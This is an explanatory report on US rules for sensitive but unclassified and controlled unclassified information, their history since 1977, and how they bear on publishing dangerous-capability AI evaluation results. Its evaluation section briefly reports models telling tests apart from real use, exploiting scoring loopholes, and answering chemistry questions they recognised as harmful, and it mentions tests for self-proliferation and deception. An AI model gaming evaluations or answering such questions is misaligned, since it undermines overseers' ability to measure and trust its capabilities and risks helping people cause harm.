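# Controls on publishing sensitive but unclassified government information, and their use on AI evaluation results

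## What counts as sensitive but unclassified information, and what is in an AI evaluation result?

Sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information is government information that officials restrict without classifying it. Individual tax records and airport security procedures are long-standing examples. The term is loosely defined, and since 2010 the United States has been replacing it with a defined category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). Reports of tests that show whether an advanced AI model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon have recently raised the same questions about release. Governments and companies both run these tests, and what they publish varies widely.

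### Classified, controlled and public information

Information is classified when an authorised official has marked it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The levels correspond to the harm that officials expect from its release: damage to national security, serious damage, or exceptionally grave damage. Executive Order 13526, which the president issued in 2009, sets most of the US rules, while the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear secrets. A reader must have both a security clearance and a need to know.

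CUI lies outside that system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) governs information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it. An official's belief that a document is sensitive does not make it CUI. Reading CUI does not require a clearance, but sharing it must serve a "lawful Government purpose", roughly any activity that the government recognises as within its legal powers.

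The remainder is "uncontrolled unclassified information", which is often not public. A routine staff memo may carry no controls and still go unpublished because nobody has decided to release it. Information becomes public when an agency puts it through its official release process, which is a separate decision from whether to control it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, even lifting the controls on a CUI document (decontrol) does not authorise its publication. A test report can therefore remain unpublished for years even if no secrecy rule prevents its release.

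### What the controls do

Safeguarding controls are rules on how people store, send and protect CUI. Holders must keep it under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, and must take care that outsiders cannot overhear them discussing it. When they destroy it, they must make sure no one can reconstruct it. Federal computer systems that hold it must meet at least the "moderate" confidentiality level in government security standards.

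Dissemination controls are rules on who may receive the information. Only the agency that designated the information as CUI may add an approved limit on who receives it, such as excluding foreign nationals. An official who has checked the agency's policy and still has significant doubt about such a limit should leave it off, because the regulation favours sharing among people otherwise allowed to receive the information.

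For example, when a university laboratory works under a government contract, dissemination rules determine whether it may receive a CUI report, and safeguarding rules determine what kind of computer it may store the report on. Giving the laboratory the report does not count as public release, however many people there read it.

### Why a marking does not settle a records request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any person the right to request records from US federal agencies, which may refuse only on grounds listed in the Act. A Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) marking is an instruction to the people who hold a document, not a ground for refusal. *Guidance regarding Controlled Unclassified Information and the Freedom of Information Act* (Fitzpatrick and Pustay, 2011) states that markings are "not dispositive" of the decision. Fitzpatrick and Pustay wrote it for the National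 Archives, which oversees CUI, and the Justice Department, which oversees FOIA. One reason they gave was that staff usually mark a document when they create it, but a FOIA reviewer has to judge its content at the time of the request, when the original reason for caution may no longer apply. Agencies also may not cite FOIA as their authority for a CUI control, since Congress passed the Act to open records.

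The marking may inform a reviewer's decision, as the National Archives (2018) explained in slides for a FOIA panel, but it does not automatically exempt the information from release. Bradley and Pustay (2018), in *Decontrolling Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, advised that information released under FOIA can generally no longer count as CUI, but the regulation gives an agency more room to keep controlling its own copy.

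The Act has nine exemptions. The first covers properly classified information, so it does not help an agency that wants to withhold an unclassified report. Four others matter most for AI test results:

- Exemption 3 (statute) applies where another law already forbids or limits disclosure. That law must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter, in the statutory wording reproduced in TTB's *Nine Exemptions*, a page from the federal alcohol and tobacco tax bureau.
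- Exemption 4 (trade secrets) covers trade secrets, and also confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside it.
- Exemption 5 (internal deliberation) covers material from before a decision, typically opinions, conclusions and recommendations, as the *E-Z Guide to FOIA Exemptions* summarises it. A memo on what to do about a test score fits better than the score.
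- Exemption 7 (law enforcement) covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement purposes, and then only where release threatens one of several listed harms, such as interference with a case or danger to someone's life.

None of these four protects unclassified information simply because it is dangerous. To withhold a hazardous technical detail, an agency has to show that a statute covers it, or that it is confidential business information, part of an internal deliberation or part of a law enforcement record.

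Even when an exemption applies, an agency may release the information unless a more specific law forbids it, as the Railroad Retirement Board's *Exemptions* explains. *Foreseeable Harm* (Holzerland and Mulvey, 2024) describes a condition Congress added in 2016. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. It must also take reasonable steps to separate the exempt passages, remove them (redaction), and release the rest. A refused requester can sue, and a federal court can order the agency to produce the records. The exemptions give an agency no basis for withholding information from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

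### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself outside its developer's control). It focuses on frontier models, which are those near or beyond the best that already exist.

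Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others are human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. In red-teaming, testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026 made up of 600 questions with ambiguous uses. The company Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still answered it. Scale withheld the data because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill.

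A score of this kind means little on its own. It depends on which version of the model the evaluators used, whether its safety filters were on, and how well they handled elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability through careful prompting, tools or extra training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators put too little effort into the test. The problem has grown because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found.

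### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, because a company's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders get. Outside evaluators also test models. For instance, a team then called ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Such groups depend on the developer for access, so they usually have to accept its conditions.

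Governments have set up their own testing units. The American unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its current name, adopted in autumn 2026, is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change followed a presidential order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though the order left the underlying legal definition unchanged for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming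 SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* noted in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

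That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, so "AISI" in a document from 2024 can mean either country's institute. UK AISI helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Five levels of detail

A report on one of these tests may disclose the test's existence, verdict, scores, method, and materials. The following example, including the details given below, is fictional and shows how these differ. A government unit tests an unreleased model on 50 network-intrusion tasks, and the model completes 18 of them.

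| Level of detail | What a reader learns | In the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A test took place | The unit tested this developer's unreleased model for intrusion skills |
| Verdict | The evaluators' conclusion | The model would give real help to a trained intruder |
| Scores | The numerical results | 18 of 50 tasks completed |
| Method | How the evaluators built, ran and graded the test | Model version, safety filters on or off, tools supplied, attempts allowed, grading rule |
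| Materials | Test items, transcripts and any vulnerabilities found | The 50 tasks, a full record of what the model did, and two software flaws that nobody has patched |

Each level supports the one above it. The verdict rests on the 18 completed tasks, a success rate of 36%. If the tasks are like a random sample of similar problems, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 50%, at 95% confidence. Without the method, a reader cannot tell whether the model had one attempt at each task or twenty.

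In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that includes information from all five levels. They ask for the number of test items, the grading process, the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the uncertainty of the scores and the reasoning that leads from scores to conclusions. From the materials, they ask for a single example item with the model's response. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they ask the developer to show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

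Ordinary practice falls well short of that. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Their collection covers AI benchmarks in general rather than dangerous-capability reports in particular, but it suggests that methods are often missing through neglect rather than for security reasons.

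The danger of publishing also does not rise steadily from the first level to the fifth. Test items and transcripts are the obvious hazard, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that others could train their own models on the test data. They also warned that elicitation techniques, which are part of the method, could be useful to an attacker. A result alone might encourage a hostile government to invest in a weapons programme. They compared this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was reportedly that it could work. Developers may also have commercial reasons to withhold the same information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's policy, which promises to share relevant evaluations publicly while taking care to minimise information hazards and "to protect commercially sensitive information". Readers may be unable to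 tell which of these two concerns caused a gap in a report.

### Where such a report belongs

Suppose the unit in the invented example is American. Its report is unclassified, so classification, the strongest and most familiar ground for secrecy, does not apply. A passage in the report qualifies as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy covers it, so the answer could differ between the two software flaws and the figure of 18 out of 50.

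Part of the report also belongs, in some sense, to the developer. The company supplied the model, perhaps with confidential details about how it works, and its rivals would like to know how an unreleased product performs. Exemption 4 may protect some of this information. Yet if the company had run a similar test on its own computers and for its own purposes, the result would not be CUI, and the company could publish it even while the government unit withheld its own.

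Other people also need parts of the report. The makers of the two flawed programs need the technical details before anyone else sees them, but have little need for the verdict. Network defenders, prospective customers and legislators need the verdict and enough of the method to judge it, but don't need details of the flaws. A single marking on the report's cover would treat all these readers alike. Evaluation findings like these already affect what reaches the public. Bengio and colleagues recorded that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

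## How did the United States create and withdraw such categories before 2010?

Before 2010, no statute defined sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information. Presidents and their advisers created the category through directives and memoranda, some of them secret, and agencies then wrote their own versions. The earliest measures were meant to protect telephone lines, because Soviet agents were listening to American calls. Objections grew when officials also began to consider who should be allowed to read the information.

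### The telephone directive of 1977

Soviet agents could intercept calls carried by microwave radio links. By January 1977 the White House had decided to move the calls of government offices and defence contractors from these links to cable. In *Securing U.S. Telecommunications*, Scowcroft and Cannon (1977) advised President Gerald Ford that cable was too scarce to solve the problem alone.

That November, Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed Presidential Directive/NSC-24 (PD/NSC-24), a classified order to the executive branch. It required agencies and their contractors to protect unclassified messages that would be useful to an adversary. The Defense Department took charge of messages related to national security. The Commerce Department handled the rest and warned private companies, which the government could only encourage to protect themselves.

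At their first meeting, the officials responsible for carrying out the directive assigned the two departments the unsettled question of which unclassified information would be useful to an adversary, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting*. By then, 11 telecommunications carriers and 17 defence contractors had received a classified briefing on the threat. The officials agreed that this secrecy was stifling honest discussion with the companies, but did not decide who would pay for the protection.

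The definition never came, which significantly hindered the Commerce Department's work, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Budget cuts ended that work in 1982, leaving only the military half of the programme. The directive caused little public dispute. It had almost no effect on ordinary businesses and citizens, and it did not restrict what anyone could read.

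### Scientific papers, 1982 to 1985

The Reagan administration also worried that Soviet-bloc researchers were collecting useful technology at open scientific meetings. Physics Today's *Making waves* recounted that Admiral Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, was among those who warned that universities and high-technology firms gave military and trade rivals many chances to pick up know-how. The government's main tool was export control law, under which describing technical data to a foreigner can count as exporting it. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from one optical engineering meeting.

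In 1982, a National Research Council panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The Corson report's recommendations had no legal force. The panel wanted basic research to stay open and warned that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology. It accepted that a few "gray areas" lay between open and classified work. For these, it thought the government could reasonably write restrictions into research contracts, which it preferred to export rules or classification.

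Cryptographers already had a separate arrangement with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The NSA had no statutory power to review independent research on codes, so it set up a voluntary review scheme with an appeals committee. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200 papers. The NSA said it had challenged nine, of which the researchers changed six and withdrew three.

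President Ronald Reagan responded to the wider dispute by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at a college, university or laboratory, the funding agency had to classify the results. Otherwise it could not restrict how researchers did the work or reported it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". The directive did not adopt the Corson panel's grey area. Agencies had to consider classification before they awarded a grant or contract. "Fundamental research" meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It did not include proprietary research or industrial development, so the directive did not protect most company work.

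The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported that the White House presented the directive as an answer to widespread concern that efforts to stop technology leaks could restrain scientific exchange. The directive also conceded little on security, since agencies could still classify dangerous results and the exception for statutes left export controls in place. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, pointed this out in a covering memorandum. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the directive had failed to resolve the dispute, because the dispute had started with export controls.

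NSDD-189 nevertheless outlasted the other directives of its decade. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it was still in force, as Knezo noted in *“Sensitive But Unclassified” and Other Federal Security Controls* (2003), a history written for Congress. The Pentagon tested the directive in February 2002 with a draft rule that would have required researchers to get approval before publishing, or even discussing, unclassified work that the military had paid for. It withdrew the draft after academics objected.

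### NSDD-145 and the danger of combined facts

A year before he signed the research directive, Reagan replaced Carter's telephone order with the much broader National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), dated 17 September 1984, which covered computers as well as telephones. NSA official J.C. Sharp told reporters that others were picking up a great deal of information from the airwaves and using it against the United States. The government was considering some 500,000 telephones with protection against eavesdropping, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group to Stop Information* (1984).

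The directive also contained the argument, which officials would use for the next twenty years, that individually harmless facts can reveal secrets when combined. Agencies therefore had to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information, including material derived from government sources, if its loss could harm national security. The protection had to be proportionate to the threat and the likely damage. As in 1977, the government would only encourage, advise and assist private companies. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the published text of the directive, does not define the sensitive category.

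In June 1985, a witness from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the category could include flight safety information, the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. The witness asked the administration to specify which types of information it meant.

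Reagan had also made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of government telephones and computers, with power to approve all security standards. Defence and intelligence officials held more than half of the 22 seats on the committee that wrote detailed policy. Yet in 1965 Congress had given the job of setting standards for government computers to the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST. Critics objected that a presidential directive was moving this work to an intelligence agency whose operations were largely secret.

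### The Poindexter policy

John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued the missing definition on 29 October 1986, and it made the dispute worse. It appeared in National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Policy No. 2 (NTISSP No. 2), which he issued under authority from NSDD-145, through the cabinet-level group that the directive had set up. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter, 1986) defined the category as information whose disclosure, loss or misuse "could adversely affect national security or other Federal Government interests".

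The last four words removed most of the limits. Poindexter's examples of other interests included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information. The policy applied to every executive department and agency, and to contractors that handled such information electronically. Each agency head would decide what was sensitive.

As written, the policy protected the government's own systems and gave no official the power to inspect a private database or turn away its customers. But officials' statements and actions gave database firms reason to fear broader controls. The White House never announced the policy or published it for comment. The industry first heard of it on 11 November 1986, when Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, told a trade convention that the only open question was which information the government would protect, including information held within industry.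 The Office of Technology Assessment judged that Fountaine had probably meant to reassure Americans that the target was Soviet access. At about the same time, the press reported that staff from the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had visited database companies to ask how they might place controls on subscribers.

Jack Simpson ran Mead Data Central, the company behind the legal database Lexis and the news database Nexis. Simpson and other executives asked how they could refuse customers or police what people looked up. Librarians feared that restrictions would reach public libraries and published journals. Physicists pointed to SPIN, an online index of physics journals that included translations from Russian. Science was moving from paper to such databases, so limiting who could search them would have limited who could follow the research.

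Supporters of controls also had a serious argument, because computer searches made it much easier to assemble scattered facts. In a well-known precedent from 1979, *The Progressive* magazine used declassified and publicly available material to prepare an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A court temporarily blocked the article, then lifted its order after a newspaper published similar information. The Senate intelligence committee reported in October 1986 that espionage had caused "a staggering loss of sensitive information", and that American openness let hostile services concentrate on the few areas that were closed. The evidence about databases in particular was weaker. A 1984 Pentagon paper concluded that they saved Soviet military industries years of research but cited no evidence, according to Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987).

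### The withdrawal of March 1987

Two House Democrats, Jack Brooks and Dan Glickman, introduced a bill in January 1987 to return the security of unclassified government computers to civilian control. Brooks then held hearings. Poindexter, who had resigned in November 1986 over the secret sale of arms to Iran, refused to testify, and a subcommittee voted to subpoena him. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Subpoena Poindexter to Explain Curbs on Data* reported that Glenn English, a Democratic member, asked where the government got the authority to control privately owned, unclassified information and whether the First Amendment forbade such control.

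Defense Department officials told the subcommittees that NSDD-145 gave them no control over private information, or over government records that the public could obtain under FOIA. They said the government needed safeguards to protect citizens' privacy, prevent unfair advantage in business and stop people from evading the law. These aims were reasonable but went well beyond countering Soviet spying, which seemed to confirm the complaint that the category had no clear limits.

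In mid-March, Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, wrote to Brooks that the White House had rescinded the policy, which had lasted less than five months. Physics Today attributed the reversal largely to politics: the Iran affair had brought in new advisers, an official inquiry had just criticised the administration's obsession with secrecy, and the database policy was easy to abandon.

The White House did not withdraw NSDD-145, the directive on which the policy was based. Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that months later the administration still had not revised the NSA's leading role.

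### The Computer Security Act and NSD-42

The Brooks bill, which became the Computer Security Act of 1987, passed the House in June 1987 and the Senate at the end of the year. The act made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive information in federal computers and left the NSA to advise on technical matters. Kenneth Allen, of the database industry's trade association, called the law "a tremendous step forward" but said it did not address all the industry's concerns (*Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, The Scientist).

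Under the Act, unclassified information was "sensitive" if its loss or misuse could harm the national interest, the conduct of federal programmes or personal privacy. This definition was nearly as broad as Poindexter's. The important difference was that the Act in effect let agencies use the label to safeguard information, but not as a ground for secrecy. Section 8 stated that the Act gave no authority to withhold records from a FOIA requester, or to restrict information that was privately owned, already public or open to disclosure under FOIA.

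On 5 July 1990, President George H.W. Bush issued National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), which rescinded NSDD-145 except for telephone protection work already under way. The new directive covers only "national security systems", meaning those that hold classified information or serve intelligence, codes, military command or weapons. The NSA's director remained national manager, but only for these systems. The security case had barely changed, and NSD-42's opening warning about foreign interception is almost identical to the one in the 1984 directive.

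The public did not see the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990) for nearly two years. Marc Rotenberg, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, requested it under FOIA in September 1990 and received it in April 1992, with a passage still removed as classified.

### Agencies make their own labels

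Agencies soon treated the Act's broad definition as authority for SBU labels. In 1995 the US Agency for International Development told its staff that people had interpreted FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects, to include the Computer Security Act. Section 8 of the Act contradicts that interpretation. By 1997 the Navy had issued guidance that all business within the federal government was sensitive but unclassified. Knezo found that the definition in the Energy Department's 1995 glossary was identical to Poindexter's.

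Two official commissions disagreed about how much protection unclassified information needed. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission estimated that as much as 75% of government-held information might be sensitive but unclassified, and it wanted better protection for it. Its concerns included air traffic control, banking and power networks, where tampering could do as much harm as disclosure. In 1997 the Moynihan commission on government secrecy counted at least 52 protective markings for unclassified information. It found that almost any employee could apply one, and that staff sometimes mistook the markings for a fourth level of classification. It concluded that the government was protecting more information than it needed to.

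After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration encouraged agencies to withhold more information. In October 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to defend agencies that refused FOIA requests, as long as the refusal had a "sound legal basis". The previous policy, from 1993, had encouraged release unless an agency could foresee harm. The House committee that oversees FOIA rejected Ashcroft's standard, but Congress did not write the foreseeable-harm test into law until 2016.

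Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went further on 19 March 2002 with a memorandum that gave agencies 90 days to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction, and anything else that someone could misuse to harm the public. Like the Poindexter policy, it was an instruction from a presidential aide and not a law. The attached guidance told agencies to protect "sensitive information related to America's homeland security" and to consider every FOIA exemption that might apply, particularly Exemption 4, for business information, and Exemption 2, for internal personnel rules. The Justice Department then read Exemption 2 broadly enough to cover documents that could help people get around the law, a reading that the Supreme Court rejected in 2011. The guidance also asked agencies to weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange case by case.

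The reason for caution was that a building plan or an assessment of a reservoir's weak points can be useful to an attacker as well as an engineer. The Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* (2006) cites an estimate that adversaries got up to 80% of their intelligence from open sources. The estimate does not measure how much damage they could do with that intelligence.

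Critics mostly accepted that some information needed protection, but objected that the Card memorandum left SBU undefined and gave people no way to appeal. The presidents of the three National Academies, which advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, warned in October 2002 that vague categories would stifle research and ultimately weaken security. The National Academy of Sciences had just restricted part of a study sponsored by the Agriculture Department. After the department reviewed the study, the Academy moved details of weaknesses in American crop protection into a separate appendix, which officials and plant scientists could apply to read but journalists and the general public could not.

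An outside commission on the Energy Department's laboratories found in 2002 that the department's definition of sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information was "so broad as to be unusable". Scientists feared breaking rules they could not interpret, and security professionals struggled to write clear standards. The commission recommended abandoning the SBU label and keeping one administrative category for unclassified information that needed control.

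Congress took a narrower approach in the Homeland Security Act of November 2002. The Act exempts from FOIA the information that companies voluntarily give the government about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. Federal employees who disclose it improperly can lose their jobs or go to prison for up to a year. Without the exemption, companies would have little reason to report their weaknesses, because a rival or an attacker could request the report. But the exemption also means that the public may not learn of a danger that both the company and the government know about. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress told the president to set procedures for protecting SBU homeland security information, but did not define SBU.

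### Fifty-six designations and two memoranda

The pressure for reform came largely from people who wanted government agencies to share more information with each other. The 9/11 Commission had urged agencies to replace a "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. Incompatible labels made sharing harder, because a police department that received a marked document from a federal agency could not easily tell what the marking required.

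President George W. Bush ordered agencies on 16 December 2005 to standardise how they designated, marked and handled SBU information. The GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reported in March 2006 that the 26 agencies it surveyed used 56 designations. Most designations had no government-wide criteria, so agencies could apply one label to different kinds of information or several labels to the same kind. The total is close to the Moynihan commission's 52, though the commission and the GAO may have counted differently.

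In May 2008, Bush issued a second memorandum that adopted CUI as the single name for terrorism-related SBU information that agencies shared, reduced the markings to three, and put the National Archives in charge. The simpler labels helped people who handled the documents but did not by themselves make more information public. The memorandum left out SBU information unrelated to terrorism, which Executive Order 13556 covered when it replaced the memorandum in 2010.

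### Who ended each measure, and what outlived it

The executive branch withdrew or replaced these measures itself, twice under pressure from Congress. No court struck any of them down, and part of each one continued elsewhere.

| Measure | How long it lasted | What ended it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD/NSC-24 | Nearly 7 years | Reagan replaced it with NSDD-145 | Existing telephone protection work |
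| NSDD-145 | Nearly 6 years | Congress passed the Computer Security Act, and Bush later issued NSD-42 | The NSA's authority over national security systems |
| NTISSP No. 2 | Under 5 months | The White House rescinded it during House hearings | Its definition, at the Energy Department |
| The 1987 Act's definition of "sensitive" | About 15 years | A 2002 law on federal information security made it moot | Agencies' own SBU labels |
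| The 2008 memorandum | About 2½ years | Executive Order 13556 replaced it | The name CUI |

The government withdrew the Poindexter policy quickly because its opponents were organised, its author had left in disgrace and a bill was already moving through Congress. Withdrawal was slow without that combination. NSDD-145 was not withdrawn until about two and a half years after Congress passed a law to remove civilian computers from the NSA's authority.

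A policy's wording could also remain in agency manuals after the White House revoked the policy. The Energy Department was still using Poindexter's definition in 2003, sixteen years after Baker's letter. The Moynihan commission had found that nobody oversaw how agencies applied such labels, so nobody was responsible for noticing when an agency kept using a revoked definition.

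## How does the present system create, limit and end a category?

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13556 on 4 November 2010 to replace agencies' own labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). Agencies could no longer create a category just by writing a policy, and the National Archives became responsible for overseeing their use of the remaining categories. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), describes the old labels as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and says that agencies often hid their policies from public view.

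### The need for a legal basis

A presidential task force had proposed a looser rule in 2009. The task force listed 117 markings then in use, in what it called a partial list, and found that agencies with weak training and oversight tended to protect too much. Its definition of CUI covered any unclassified information for which a statute, a regulation or "departmental or agency policy" created a compelling need for control. The Federation of American Scientists, in *New Framework Proposed for “Sensitive” Govt Info* (2009), called this "disturbingly lax" because it gave an agency's own policy the same standing as a law. An agency could have written a policy to restrict whatever it liked and then cited that policy as its authority.

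Obama's order instead requires each category to have a basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. Many advocates of open government praised the order, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. But it left out the task force's proposal that controls on CUI expire after ten years if no other disclosure deadline applied.

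The detailed rules took almost six more years. The final rule, the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), took effect in November 2016 as Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 2002).

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a law is a sufficient basis for a CUI category if it requires agencies to control a type of information or specifically permits them to. A law stating that an agency "is responsible for protecting" certain records is specific enough, but an agency head's general power to make decisions or assess risks is not, whatever its source. So a statute that only authorised a government unit to test AI models would not allow the unit to mark its results as CUI.

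### From a law to a category

An agency that wants to rely on a new legal basis must submit it to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that runs the CUI programme. ISOO approves the category and lists it in a public registry, with its legal authority and the marking staff must use. Agencies may use only the categories in the registry.

Under the order, ISOO must accept as a category any unclassified information that meets the legal test, even if it thinks the secrecy is unwise. It may still settle conflicts between categories and choose the markings. The registry is therefore a check on whether a control is lawful, but it offers little protection against a bad law or policy.

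Besides Congress, an agency can supply the legal basis by issuing a regulation, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, can do so by issuing a memorandum that applies across the government. The change log of the National Archives' *CUI Registry* cites OMB memoranda as authority for the privacy category. The White House could probably create a category for AI evaluations this way. An instruction to a single testing unit would be a much weaker basis, since it is hard to describe as government-wide policy.

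An agency can also ask ISOO to protect information provisionally while the agency develops a suitable law, regulation or policy, according to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidance*. ISOO added nine provisional categories to the registry in September 2018. Provisional protection is useful when a new danger appears before officials can write rules for it, but it lets controls begin before their legal basis exists.

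Once a category is in the registry, staff decide whether a document, or part of one, belongs in it. Under the order, they must not designate information as CUI if there is "significant doubt" about whether they should.

### Basic, Specified and the marking itself

CUI Basic is information that a law or policy tells agencies to protect without saying how. The same standard controls apply to all of it. CUI Specified is information for which the law or policy sets its own handling rules. For example, only people with a special sworn status may see census records, and they may use them only for statistics. Specified controls are not always stricter than Basic ones, and Basic rules apply to anything the Specified rules don't cover.

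Special rules make the system harder to use. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, complained that CUI had grown to more than 124 categories, about half of them Specified. ISOO has been working with agencies to move older categories from Specified to Basic and has set a very high threshold for any new authority that departs from the Basic protections.

Every CUI document must carry a banner with the word "CONTROLLED" or the letters "CUI", and must identify the agency that designated it. If the information is CUI Specified, the banner must also name the category. The regulation encourages agencies to mark each section separately, so that readers can tell which paragraphs are controlled. If an agency doesn't do this, one controlled paragraph can make a long report look sensitive throughout.

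Staff must follow the handling rules for information that qualifies as CUI even if the banner is missing. They may add a stamp such as "Draft" or "Deliberative" to show that a document is unfinished, but the stamp does not limit who may read it.

Any further limit on who may read the information must come from ISOO's approved list, so an agency cannot invent its own limit to keep a report from a particular critic. The limits ISOO has added include ones for lawyers' communications with their clients and for lawyers' working papers.

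### What a marking does not permit

Agencies must not use CUI to conceal illegality, negligence, ineptitude or anything else "embarrassing to any person, any agency, the Federal Government, or any of their partners". Those partners could include a company that submitted its AI model for testing. An agency therefore could not mark a poor safety result as CUI merely to spare the developer embarrassment. It could still mark the result as CUI if a separate law protected it as confidential business information.

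The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing unit, has its own version of these rules (Department of Commerce, 2019). They list knowingly or negligently designating information as CUI in violation of the order's requirements as a reportable incident, along with leaks and lost equipment. Staff must report suspected misuse immediately, and the department's CUI manager must receive the results of an investigation within 48 hours of discovery. Penalties range from counselling to dismissal, and can be criminal in some cases.

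These protections depend heavily on the agency's willingness to investigate itself, because neither the order nor the regulation gives anyone a right to sue over a breach.

A CUI marking does not settle a FOIA request, and it has no bearing on whether an agency may release information at its own discretion or on what it must give Congress or a court. Agencies should normally seek a written agreement from outside recipients of CUI, but they may share it with congressional committees without one. A marking does not change whistleblower protections.

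The system has sometimes been less clear in practice. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an audit of the Defense Department because it feared that CUI was weakening oversight. The department's inspector general found haphazard and inconsistent procedures, and attributed them to mistakes rather than deliberate abuse. One problem was that the department and the National Archives disagreed about whether members of the legislative branch counted as "federal government officials".

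### Who can challenge a marking

Anyone with authorised access who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong should tell the agency. They may do so anonymously, and the agency must not retaliate. It must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable, let the challenger explain the objection and identify the official who will decide. If the two sides cannot resolve the dispute, ISOO can settle it, and a party that disagrees with ISOO may appeal through OMB to the president.

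The controls stay in place while a challenge is being decided, so a slow decision keeps the information restricted for longer. The process is also designed for people who can already see the information. A university researcher who received a marked test report under an agreement could dispute the marking, but a journalist who had only heard about the report would have to make a FOIA request.

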